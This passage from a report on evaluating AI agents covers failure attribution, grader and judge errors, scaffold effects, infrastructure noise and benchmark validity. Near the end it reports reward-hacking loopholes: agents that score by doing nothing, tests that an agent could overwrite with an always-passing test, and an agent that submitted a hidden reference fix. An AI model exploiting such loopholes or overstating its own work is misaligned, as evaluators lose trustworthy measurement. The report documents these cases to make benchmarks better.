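The most direct way to find a weak part is to replace one part at a time, keep everything else the same and rerun the test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends replacing the agent, the scaffold and the environment this way, and checking whether the failure goes away with the part that was replaced. This also helps avoid blaming a model for a fault in the test.

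If the help desk's developers gave the model the right document every time, accuracy would rise from 73% to 80%, a gain of 7 points. If they instead had an expert write the answers, and the expert was always right with the right document but no better than the model without it, accuracy would rise to 91%, a gain of 18 points. Doing both would raise accuracy to 100%, a gain of 27 points, which is 2 more than the sum of the separate gains.

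The missing 2 points come from questions where the retriever picks the wrong document and the model would fail even with the right one. Fixing only one part leaves these questions unanswered, so the failures can't be attributed to either part alone.

Removing the retriever would reduce accuracy from 73% to about 10%, a loss of 63 points. Removing the model would leave no answers at all, a loss of 73 points. These losses can't be read as each part's share of the credit, because they add up to 136 points and the whole system scores only 73.

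Swapping one part of a system gives causal evidence about how that part affects that system, provided the evaluator repeats the runs. The effect may differ in another system. For example, a retriever that returns more text may help one model and hurt another.

### Disturbing the input and comparing records

Developers can't always swap a part, and they often have no reference answers for the intermediate stages. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, offer a method that needs neither:

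1. Run the system on an ordinary input and record which components ran and what each produced.
2. Alter the input in a way that should not change the result, for example by adding fog to a photograph, and run the system again.
3. Compare each component's two outputs using fixed rules. For an object detector, every object found in the foggy photograph must also appear in the clear one, with the same label and nearly the same position.
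4. Give a component 1 if it keeps all its rules and 0 if it breaks any. Multiply these scores, so that the system fails if any component does.
5. Over all the failures, count how often each component broke a rule or ran in only one of the two runs.
6. Divide each component's count by the total for all components to get its share of the blame.

They tested it on a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles, in which an object detector passes signs and signals to five classifiers, though only two of the classifiers ran during the tests. The detector got the highest blame score under all ten kinds of image corruption reported. However, the published scores can't be the shares that step 6 produces, because those would add up to 1, and the published scores add up to 0.85 for fog and 0.25 for one kind of noise.

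The method measures consistency, so a component passes if it makes the same mistake twice. It also counts a broken rule as a system failure even if the final output is still right. Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that the scores are correlations. A classifier may change its output only because the detector gave it a worse image, and then both components appear responsible.

Agents would be harder to test this way because SETA needs deterministic runs to match the two records, and two runs of an agent can diverge even with identical input. An evaluator would first have to measure how much the records differ between undisturbed runs.

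### Sorting failures into types

Another approach is to read the trajectories of failed runs and label what went wrong. Several 2026 papers use MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025 for multi-agent systems, in which several agents pass work to each other. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), MAST organises 1,642 trajectories from seven software frameworks into 14 types of failure. The types fall into three groups. With examples from *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), these are:

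- System design, such as ignoring the task's instructions or repeating steps without progress.
- Misalignment between agents, such as withholding information or disregarding a colleague's input.
- Task verification, such as stopping too early or approving a wrong result.

People and models can apply these labels fairly consistently. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports that MAST's model labeller reached 94% accuracy against expert labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77. Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement. But *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a failure that matched no single type, in which agents converged on a midpoint between their views.

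Labels also depend on what the labeller sees. In *MAESTRO* (2026), model judges disagreed about why runs had failed, even though they all saw the same final responses and correct answers. They did not see the trajectories, which probably made it harder to identify the causes.

Label counts help evaluators decide what to investigate, but they don't show what caused the failures. *Ask Your Advisor*, for instance, labels only failed runs. If 30% of an agent's failed runs contain repeated steps, the repetition may not be the cause, because 30% of its successful runs might contain repeated steps too. A label can also point to the wrong moment, as when "approved a wrong result" describes the last chance to catch an error that began somewhere else.

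Sometimes the developer should look at that last chance anyway. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that some agents received a correction or new evidence during a discussion but did not change their final answer. It concludes that the main problem is often the failure to correct a mistake, so more rounds of debate won't necessarily help.

In a passage that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes, Cemri and colleagues argue that better models won't be enough to remove all 14 types of failure, because a badly organised group can fail even if its members are capable. They may be right, but labelling failures can't prove it. One could test the claim by putting a stronger model into the same organisation and counting the failures again.

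### Asking a model where a run went wrong

Reading trajectories takes people a long time, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the agent and step responsible for a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark for this purpose. It contains human-labeled failed runs, 126 from agent teams that an algorithm assembled and 58 from teams that people designed, according to *StepFinder* (2026).

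In August 2026, *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reported these results with Claude Opus 5:

| Runs | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm-generated teams | Checking one step at a time | 54.4% | 42.4% |
| Algorithm-generated teams | Influence graphs | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Hand-crafted teams | Checking one step at a time | 58.6% | 25.9% |
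| Hand-crafted teams | Influence graphs | 63.8% | 29.3% |

The best earlier result for identifying the right step on algorithm-generated teams was 51.6%, so the improvement amounts to four or five runs. For hand-crafted teams, 29.3% is 17 runs out of 58, with a 95% interval of about 18% to 41%. Identifying the right agent is easier than identifying the right step because an agent may take many steps. A developer may also be satisfied with a near miss, and *DeFA* (2026) reports whether a method comes within one or three steps of the labelled step.

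Who&When Pro is a much larger successor, with 12,326 failed runs. *ReCast* (2026) describes how the dataset's makers inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept those that then failed, so they know where each error is. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) reports that models now find the error in single-agent runs almost every time, and it leaves those runs out of its tests for that reason.

Good results on inserted errors may not carry over to natural failures. An inserted error is a single mistake in a run that otherwise worked, whereas a natural failure can contain several. Tests with inserted errors also need repeated runs to be convincing, because an agent that succeeded once may fail the next time even without an inserted error.

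Researchers also differ somewhat on which step counts as the mistake. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines it as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. *CoEvo-RSI* looks for the step at which the failure becomes unrecoverable. Suppose the airline's agent misreads a reservation number at step 3, misses a chance to notice the wrong passenger's name at step 7, and cancels the booking at step 9. The mistake is at step 3 under the first definition, but under the second it is at step 9, because the agent could still have recovered before the cancellation.

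These methods are more dependable over many runs. In the original Who&When study, all three methods correctly identified which agent was most often responsible across the hand-crafted runs, though they were often wrong about individual runs. The airline could reasonably use such a tool to choose which component to examine next, but shouldn't use it to decide what happened to a particular passenger.

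### Failures that belong to no single part

All of these methods can name a cause for a failure even when there is no good one to name. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a failure in which out-of-date retrieved information leads to a plausible but wrong plan, another agent carries out the plan faithfully, and a check that works correctly detects the problem too late. Blaming the agent that wrote the faulty code would lead the developer to fix the wrong thing. The same work recommends recording the cause as unresolved when the evidence fits several explanations.

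A system can give wrong answers even when every part works as its designers intended. Suppose the airline tells its retriever to return all versions of a rule, so that staff can look up old cases, and tells its model to rely on the most detailed passage. If last year's baggage rule is more detailed than the current one, passengers get the wrong allowance. Each instruction is sensible, and the retriever and the model would each pass a test on their own, so only testing them together reveals the problem.

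### Does a score belong to the model or the scaffold?

An agent's model and scaffold can fit each other well or badly in the same way. Take two invented models in two invented scaffolds:

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60% | 50% |
| Model Y | 50% | 60% |

Both models average 55% and so do both scaffolds. On these averages neither choice matters, yet a bad pairing costs 10 points. Statisticians call this an interaction, and calculate it for each pair as

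interaction = pair's score − model's average − scaffold's average + overall average

For model X in scaffold 1, that is 60 − 55 − 55 + 55 = 5 points.

In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects by crossing four scaffolds with several models on six benchmarks, for a total of 52,168 trajectories. The ranking of the scaffolds changed with both the model and the benchmark. They applied the interaction formula to how often runs ended normally and produced gradable output, and found that a scaffold-model pairing could do better than expected on one benchmark and worse than expected on another.

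The effects can be small among good coding scaffolds. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired or removed faulty tasks from SWE-bench Pro and ran three models in three scaffolds on the remaining 642. The table gives the share of tasks solved.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

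They divided up the variation in whether a run succeeded and found that differences between tasks explained 31.7% of it. Models explained only 2.65%, interactions 0.36% and scaffolds 0.29%. The rest was variation between individual runs. Because single runs vary so much, small shares can still matter. The models' 2.65% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4 points between their average scores, and the scaffolds' 0.29% to about 1.3 points.

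GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solve nearly everything, which leaves a scaffold little room to help them. Inkling, the weakest of the three models, is also the most sensitive to its scaffold. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found a similar pattern with chains of programming requests that build on one another. Three of its four models completed about as many chains in most other scaffolds as in mini-SWE-agent. The fourth, GLM-5.3-Flash, did worse in every other scaffold, by up to 29 points. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that *Harness-Bench* (2026), which compares scaffolds on 300 tasks, also found weaker models more sensitive.

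A scaffold can affect the stability of a model's results more than the ranking of models. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models on AI research tasks, each in three scaffold settings, and the models ranked in the same order in every setting. Changing the scaffold shifted a model's best score in three runs by at most 0.035, but shifted its three-run average by up to 0.055.

Public leaderboards make scaffolds look more important than most of these experiments do. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analysed entries on the SWE-bench leaderboard. The same model's scores typically spanned 15.6 points across scaffolds, while scores for different models in the same scaffold spanned 12.0. Repeat entries of the same model and scaffold differed by 5.4. But different teams submitted these entries at different times, and a team that puts more work into its scaffold may also tune it for one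 model.

Some scaffold effects come from how the scaffold is connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. In their own tests, OpenCode's lower score with one Qwen model coincided with responses that hit the output limit and that OpenCode did not continue. A different model might never reach that limit, and a small change to OpenCode might remove the deficit.

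At the other extreme, the scaffold can do so much that the choice of model hardly affects the score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* examines a data-collection test whose scaffold retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. When the researchers left these decisions to the model and graded the records themselves instead of their format, scores ranged from 0.974 out of 1 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two older open models.

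The share of a score that is due to the model therefore depends on which models, scaffolds and tasks an experiment includes. Adding one badly connected scaffold would raise the share due to scaffolds without changing any of the models.

For anyone who still wants to rank models, Hardy and colleagues work out what would make the ranking more dependable. With n tasks and s scaffolds, they estimate its reliability as

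reliability = M / (M + T/n + S/s + E/(n × s))

M is the variance from lasting differences between models, T is the variance from models suiting different tasks, and S is the variance from models suiting different scaffolds. E is the remaining variance. Adding tasks shrinks T/n and E/(n × s) but does not change S/s. On the web-browsing benchmark Online-Mind2Web, an infinite number of similar tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. No benchmark in the data, which come largely from HAL, would gain more than about 0.10 this way. Where S/s is the largest source of error, an evaluator would do better to spend the money running the same models in another scaffold.

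## Graders, test environments and their errors

A benchmark can rank models and scaffolds correctly only if its grader usually gives the right verdict. A wrong verdict looks like a right one in a table of results, so evaluators have to test the grader as well as the agent. The test environment can also fail, for example by running out of memory or reporting a change it never made.

### What each kind of grader has to go on

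A grader can catch an error only if the error appears in the information it receives. The middle column of the table follows a classification by Im, and the last column applies it to the customer who wants to cancel her uninsured economy booking.

| Grader | What it works from | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Script | The final database and the gold state | A refusal given without opening the booking record |
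| Model judge | The conversation and tool calls, sometimes also the policy | A forbidden cancellation at the end of a polite, orderly chat |
| Person | The conversation, tool calls and policy | A violation of a clause that people read in different ways |

To grade with a script, someone has to write down the correct result for every task in advance. Nobody does that for real customers' requests, so companies usually use a model judge to grade live chats.

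People are the usual standard for checking the other two, but they are slow. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) needed about 500 hours of human work to produce 2,458 yes-or-no labels, or about 12 minutes each. People also disagree. When two annotators in Im's study judged whether agents had followed a written policy, they gave the same answer for 65% of runs. After meeting to settle their criteria, they tried again and agreed on only 74%.

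### A judge that agrees with itself

A grader is repeatable if it gives the same verdict whenever it is given the same run, and correct if that verdict is true. A grader that passes every run is repeatable, but its verdicts can't be used to separate good runs from bad ones.

Im measured both qualities on 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench. Agents built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini attempted each task 24 times between them, for a total of 2,160 runs. GPT-4.1 mini then judged every run twice from the transcript, without seeing the gold state or the policy. Its two verdicts matched on 98.2% of runs, but its final verdict matched the gold-state script's on only 56.2%. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the script failed, and failed only 17 of the 1,153 that the script passed.

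To find out which grader was wrong, Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the runs without seeing any grader's verdict. The script's verdict on whether the agent had handled the request correctly matched the human label in an estimated 82% of runs, and the judge's matched in 58%. An outside annotator would have been more independent, but the gap is large.

In 11 of the 120 runs, the agent changed the database when the policy forbade it. The judge passed all 11. A judge with a 50% chance of catching each one would miss all 11 only about once in 2,000 tries. Adding the policy to the judge's instructions made no difference.

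Im then gave three OpenAI models the full transcripts, because the first test had cut long ones short. The table also includes the gold-state script and a simple check that calls no model. This check tests only whether the task required a database change and whether one occurred.

| Grader | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct runs failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
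| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple change check | 0 | 2 |
| Gold-state script | 0 | 9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly the best judge without the policy. With the policy, it caught every forbidden change but also failed 40 of the 55 runs that people considered fully correct, so an airline using it would have to reread most of its good chats.

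The simple check does well here because it tests specifically for forbidden changes. But it missed 29 of the 53 runs in which the agent made the wrong decision about changing data. In most of those 29, the agent made a change when one was due but got the content or timing wrong. Somebody also has to record in advance whether each kind of request calls for a change, though that is much less work than writing out a full gold state.

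### How a lenient judge hides differences

A judge that passes bad runs makes every agent look better, and it also makes the agents look alike. Let s be an agent's true success rate, f the share of good runs that the judge fails, and g the share of bad runs that it passes. Then

measured success = s × (1 − f) + (1 − s) × g

Based on the human labels in Im's main test, GPT-4.1 mini has an f of about 3% and a g of about 92%. If the airline used a judge with these error rates, agents A and B, which actually succeed 80% of the time, would each score 95.9%. Agent C, which actually succeeds 70% of the time, would score 95.5%. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − f − g, or about 0.045, so the 10-point gap shrinks to less than half a point.

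An evaluator who knows f and g can calculate s from the measured score. With a judge this lenient, however, this correction turns a one-point error in the measured score into a 22-point error in s. The correction is practical only for a judge that separates good runs from bad ones fairly well.

Repeatability checks can miss bias in model judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments of chatbot answers from 21 model judges. Two of the judges had repeatability scores above 0.95 but were strongly biased by the order of the answers. Agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are correct either. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the grading instructions without using human labels made model judges agree more with each other, but not with people.

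### Judges compared with experts

In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six experts on web agents reviewed 1,302 runs from five benchmarks. The researchers compared the experts' verdicts with those of 12 model judges and the benchmarks' own scripts. A grader's precision is the share of its passed runs that actually succeeded, and its recall is the share of successful runs that it passed.

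| Grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' own scripts | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge | 68.8% | 81.6% |

No judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each judge passed were failures. The scripts had higher precision, but they rejected 44% of the successful runs. For example, one question asked for the national park closest to Maine's largest city. An agent named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, and the script failed the answer because it accepted only the park's name.

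Scripts usually underestimated agents' success rates, and judges usually overestimated them. On the WebArena benchmark, experts put GPT-4o ahead of Qwen2.5-VL, by 42.3% to 33.3%. Both the scripts (29.5% to 25.6%) and the GPT-4o judge (52.6% to 50.0%) put Qwen ahead. Qwen's lead was only two or three runs in each case, but the results show that graders with opposite biases can produce the same wrong ranking.

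The judges tended to accept the agent's account of its own work. In one task, an agent asked to buy a box of cereal put it in the basket and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. The judges also had trouble with side effects. When GPT-4o mini flagged a run for possible unintended side effects, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time.

### Breaking the verdict into smaller questions

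These judges are old models, and each had to decide for itself whether the whole run succeeded. Many evaluators now give the judge a rubric, a list of specific requirements to check one by one. A coding rubric might require the agent to run the tests before it finishes.

Peng and colleagues tested 18 models on the 2,458 labelled items, each of which pairs one requirement with a research report or a coding agent's trajectory. Their measure gives equal weight to both kinds of answer:

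balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of met requirements judged met + share of unmet requirements judged unmet)

The best judge of research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 94.7%, and the best judge of coding trajectories, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4%. Trained human annotators did about as well, averaging 94.5% and 90.5% respectively against the final labels. A judge that always answered "met" would score 50%, and GPT-4.1 mini would score about 52% on the same scale for its verdicts on whole runs in Im's main test.

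Stronger models explain part of that difference. The questions are also easier, because each concerns a single requirement and the researchers removed the roughly 6% of requirements that were vague or impossible to verify. Errors can still compound over a long rubric. A judge with an independent 90% chance of being right about each of ten requirements gets all ten right only about 35% of the time.

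How the evaluator uses the judge also matters:

- Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority answer helped, but there was little further gain after three to five votes. Repetition can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.
- Three of the strongest judges mostly made different mistakes. On average, only 16% of their errors overlapped for research reports and 21% for coding, which suggests that a panel of different models could catch more errors than repeated votes by one.
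- Putting four or five requirements into one request lowered every tested model's score on coding trajectories, often by more than ten points. These trajectories average 49,000 tokens.

The annotators were trained but not specialists in the subjects of the reports. Specialist work seems harder for model judges. *FrontierFinance* (2026) compared a model judge's grades with those of finance experts on long financial tasks and found a correlation of 0.204 without a rubric and 0.627 with one. Human graders' scores correlated with the lead expert's at 0.965. Results for coding are more encouraging. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), two model judges agreed with people on rubric items with kappas (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.78 and 0.84.

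The airline could reasonably use a judge for narrow questions, such as whether the agent asked why the customer was cancelling. Before relying on the judge to detect forbidden cancellations, the airline should test it on chats known to contain them.

### Scripts that fail good runs and pass bad ones

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 runs of agents operating websites and desktop software, all of which official scripts had marked as failures. Two model judges examined every run, and two groups of people independently examined 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed.

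| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Agent had succeeded | Task was broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |

Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong. In one OSWorld task, an agent had to show the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data. Some AssistantBench runs failed because the search engine returned an error or the site required visitors to prove they were human. WorkArena's scripts, which check specific fields in business records, made no detectable errors.

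The 15.3% is a rough estimate, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. On the 104 runs that all four reviewers checked, their individual estimates of the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. Still, errors of this size would matter. If 10.7% of the runs that scripts marked as failures were really successes, as in this sample overall, an agent with a score of 40% would really have succeeded 46% of the time. An agent with a score of 80% would gain only 2 points, so the true gap between the two would be smaller than the published one.

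Dong and colleagues reviewed only failures, so they could not find runs that scripts had wrongly passed. *Veritas* (2026) looked for that error by feeding flawed solutions to official graders. In 33 of 146 τ²-bench tasks, the grader accepted a nearly correct result, though it rejected an agent that did nothing. In another 24, an agent could pass the database comparison by doing nothing. In the programming benchmark DeepSWE, the graders for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to a correct patch with one piece missing. These tests show what the graders would accept, but not how often real agents benefit from the errors.

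Script errors also make it harder to test model-based graders. *VeriCUA* (2026), a grader that explores the environment to check an agent's work, appeared to wrongly pass 28 OSWorld runs, but in about 18 of those cases the official script was wrong.

A tool in the environment can also mislead the grader. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found a medical benchmark in which a tool reports that it saved data when it did not, and the grader accepts the report as evidence. The auditors replayed ten reference solutions from the benchmarks they examined and no verdicts changed, but they had no runs from real agents to replay.

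Faulty tasks can lower agents' scores while leaving their ranking largely unchanged. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points, but the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.958. Errors that depend on how an agent behaves are more likely to change the ranking, because they affect some agents and not others.

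### An agent that the grader ignored half the time

The ungraded runs and double-counted costs that Liu found in HAL are errors of this uneven kind. Liu found these and other errors by recalculating the results of HAL and τ²-bench from their published records, without running any agents.

HAL tested nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks in two scaffolds, one written for the benchmark and one for general use. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution looks up or changes something in the database, the general-purpose scaffold scored 13 points lower than the benchmark-specific one. This gap could suggest that general-purpose agents perform much worse on specialised work.

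τ-bench's grader runs only when a conversation formally ends, either because the agent transfers the customer to a human or because the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The general-purpose scaffold often sent a closing message and exited before either happened, so HAL recorded the run as a failure. Only 51% of this scaffold's runs reached the grader, compared with 98% for the specialised scaffold.

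Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions and applied τ-bench's grading rule to the ungraded runs. The general-purpose scaffold's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, closing its 13-point gap with the other scaffold. Most of the gain came from tasks in which an unchanged database counts as correct, so an agent could pass them by doing nothing. The other scaffold could do the same, so the comparison is fair, but it isn't strong evidence of skill. On tasks that require a change to the database, the rate rose only from 28% to 33%, though 23 ungraded runs had made the right change and been counted as failures.

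HAL double-counted costs because its software often recorded the same model call twice, once in a wrapper program and once in the provider's code, and then added the two records together. Reported usage was exactly double the actual usage in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. One Claude Opus 4.1 entry showed $149.98 for a run that had cost $74.99.

HAL's trajectories also contained actions that the agents had never taken. To work out the gold state, τ-bench's grader performs the correct actions in the same environment the agent used, and the environment adds them to the list of the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools, yet the list showed the complete correct sequence. Researchers who use these lists to diagnose failures or train models are therefore relying partly on the grader's actions.

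### Regrading old runs

Benchmark developers often fix a grader and then regrade saved runs with it so that old and new results stay comparable. Liu tested this on τ²-bench and found that regrading can change scores substantially.

| Tasks | What had changed | Effect of regrading |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | Announced corrections to the grader | One model rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth |
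| Airline | The criteria for 14 of 50 tasks, with no warning about comparability | Scores moved by between −7 and +2.5 points, and two models swapped places |
| Telecom | The regrading command did not recognise one agent's name and left out the customer's tools | Four scores fell by 59 to 82 points |

The banking change was a valid and properly announced correction, but it still reordered the leaderboard. The telecom error was a bug. The command printed warnings but still produced a score, and anyone who copied only the score would have taken it for a real result.

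Liu reported the HAL errors on 3 September 2026. HAL's maintainers reproduced all three and replied on 7 October. By then, the leaderboard carried warnings. As of 3 November, HAL's maintainers had not recalculated the costs or changed the archived records, and the maintainers of τ-bench and τ²-bench had not answered Liu's reports.

Liu proposes five checks, most of which take a few lines of code:

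- Publish the share of runs that reached the grader.
- Count each model call once, and show the ratio between all logged usage and the usage that remains after removing duplicates.
- Label every recorded action with whoever took it: the agent, the simulated customer or the grader.
- Name the version of the grader behind each score, and publish the changes whenever old runs are regraded.
- Put a list of known errors inside the downloadable archive, because people who have already copied the data won't see a notice on a website.

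Two leaderboards are too few to show how common such errors are. Liu expects other benchmarks to have them too because they are built in similar ways, which is reasonable but untested. Audits can also contain errors, and the first version of Liu's audit missed signs of grading in the middle of 73 records. A later version corrected the figures.

### Memory and time limits

The same agent can score differently on different computers, even with a perfect grader. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026), engineers ran one Claude model in one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and changed only the computing resources. The strictest of their six settings stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended memory, and the most generous set no limit.

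| Resources allowed | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Success compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as recommended | 5.8% | – |
| Three times as much | 2.1% | no significant difference |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

The first step removed many crashes without clearly raising the score, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond three times the recommendation, success rose faster than crashes fell. The extra memory let the agent use methods that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages.

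One task involves fitting a statistical model. Some language models start by installing a full set of data-science tools, which under a tight limit uses up the memory before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and succeed. The memory limit therefore determines whether the task rewards economy or good use of plentiful resources, both of which are worth testing.

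The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten runs each. The engineers noticed that scores seemed to vary with the time of day, perhaps because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but they did not measure this. They advise readers to doubt any lead under 3 points unless the test conditions are documented and matched.

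Time limits can affect scores far more. Buchanan and colleagues found that moving an OpenAI model to a different scaffold lowered its accuracy on the repaired Terminal-Bench by up to 29.9 points. Allowing more time per task closed the gap, so the second scaffold had scored lower only because it was slower.

Terminal-Bench has since adopted Anthropic's method of choosing limits. Version 4.0 gives the agent eight hours for every task, and leading models now rarely or never run out of time. Its version numbers also indicate whether old results can be reused. If the first number changes, users must run the agents again. If the second changes, they can regrade saved runs, and if the third changes, old scores remain valid.

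### What benchmark papers leave out

Readers can allow for such differences only if evaluators publish them. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) began with two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for supposedly the same model differed by about ten points. Moghadasi and Ghaderi still could not tell which to cite after an afternoon of reading.

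Researchers scored eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older question or programming tests. Each paper received 0, 0.5 or 1 for how fully it described each of these: the benchmark version, the scaffold and environment, the model's settings, the cost, and the types of failure. The scaffold field did not apply to the older tests. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the others 0.66. None of the agent papers gave the cost of running the models or identified the exact software image of its test environment.

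The scaffold field raises the agent average, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that it pulls the average down. In their own figures, agent papers averaged 0.44 on that field, so leaving it out would lower the papers' overall score to 0.36.

A single auditor scored all the papers in one pass, and many of the decisions between "partly" and "fully" disclosed were close. The sample is small and covers the papers that introduced the benchmarks, not later reports of results. The audit is good evidence that these well-known papers omit important details, but not that agent research as a whole averages 0.38.

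### What has to accompany a score

Readers need to know what ran, under what conditions, and how far to trust the verdicts. The record below for agent A is invented, but most of its entries are based on Liu's checks, Anthropic's advice on resources, and the fields that Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose.

| Information | Example for agent A |
|---|---|
| System | Exact model and scaffold versions, instructions, tools, settings and dates of the runs |
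| Tasks | Version of the benchmark, all 100 tasks |
| Environment | Exact software image, guaranteed memory, the level at which the software stops a task, and the time limit |
| Runs | 5 per task, of which 495 of 500 reached the grader |
| Result | 381 passes, or 77% of graded runs |
| Grader | Exact version; in a check by people, it had failed 2 of 40 good runs and passed 1 of 20 bad ones |
| Cost | Tokens of each kind, price list and date |
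| Failures | Number of wrong changes, missed changes, timeouts and crashes |
| Evidence | Trajectories that identify who took each action |

Software can write most of this record automatically. Moghadasi and Ghaderi provide additions to two open-source agent programs that do this, each about 30 lines long. Having people check the grader takes more work, but readers can't interpret the 77% without that check.

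The check found that the grader failed 5% of good runs and passed 5% of bad ones, so the earlier formula gives an estimated true success rate of s = (0.77 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.05) = 80%. But the figure for bad runs comes from one mistake in only 20 runs, and the real share that the grader passes could be anywhere from almost zero to 25%. That uncertainty alone puts agent A's success rate between about 74% and 81%. Having people check more of the agent's failed runs would narrow this range, but running the agent more often would not.

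## Whether test results carry over to real use

The airline can check every entry in agent A's record and still not know how A will do with next month's customers. People who design exams face the same problem, and they distinguish two kinds of validity. Construct validity is how well a test measures the quality it is said to measure. Predictive validity is how well its scores forecast something outside the test, such as how students who pass an entrance exam do at university.

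For the airline, construct validity depends on whether an agent has to understand the cancellation policy to pass. Predictive validity depends on whether an agent that scores 80% will serve about 80% of real customers correctly, or at least more of them than an agent that scores 70%.

A test can measure a skill accurately or predict performance in real use without doing both. A quiz on airline trivia doesn't measure whether an agent can handle a cancellation, but it might still rank agents correctly if stronger models are better at both. Even a perfect test of cancellations predicts little about an agent's overall performance if most customers write about baggage.

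### Scoring 38% by doing nothing

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent that returns only empty responses scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, more than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The grader passes any run of these tasks that leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that says nothing passes just like one that correctly refuses. The GPT-4o agent must have failed some tasks that it could have passed by staying silent. Only 6% of τ-bench's retail tasks have this flaw.

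When an agent can score points by doing nothing, an evaluator can publish the do-nothing score next to the others or report separately on tasks that require a change. The paired tasks in AgentAbstain go further, because an agent that never acts scores zero on them.

Zhu and colleagues call this a failure of task validity, which requires that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability in question. They distinguish it from outcome validity, which requires that the grader passes a run if and only if the agent did the task. A score measures an ability only if both hold. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist turns the two conditions into specific checks. For task validity, these include:

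- Clear away anything left over from earlier tasks.
- Keep the correct answers where the agent cannot reach them.
- Freeze the environment when the benchmark comes out.
- Write a program that solves the tasks, to prove that they are solvable.
- Look into odd results. If agents keep failing easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard ones, there may be a shortcut.

Seven of ten popular benchmarks failed on task validity, and seven failed on outcome validity. In SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, the tests were stored in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite them without the password. It could replace them with a test that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the work.

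Agents sometimes use such loopholes. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a SWE-bench Pro run in which the agent was supposed to diagnose a connection fault. The agent could read the original fix and the hidden tests in its container, and it submitted that fix as its patch.

### Tests that ask for more than the task does

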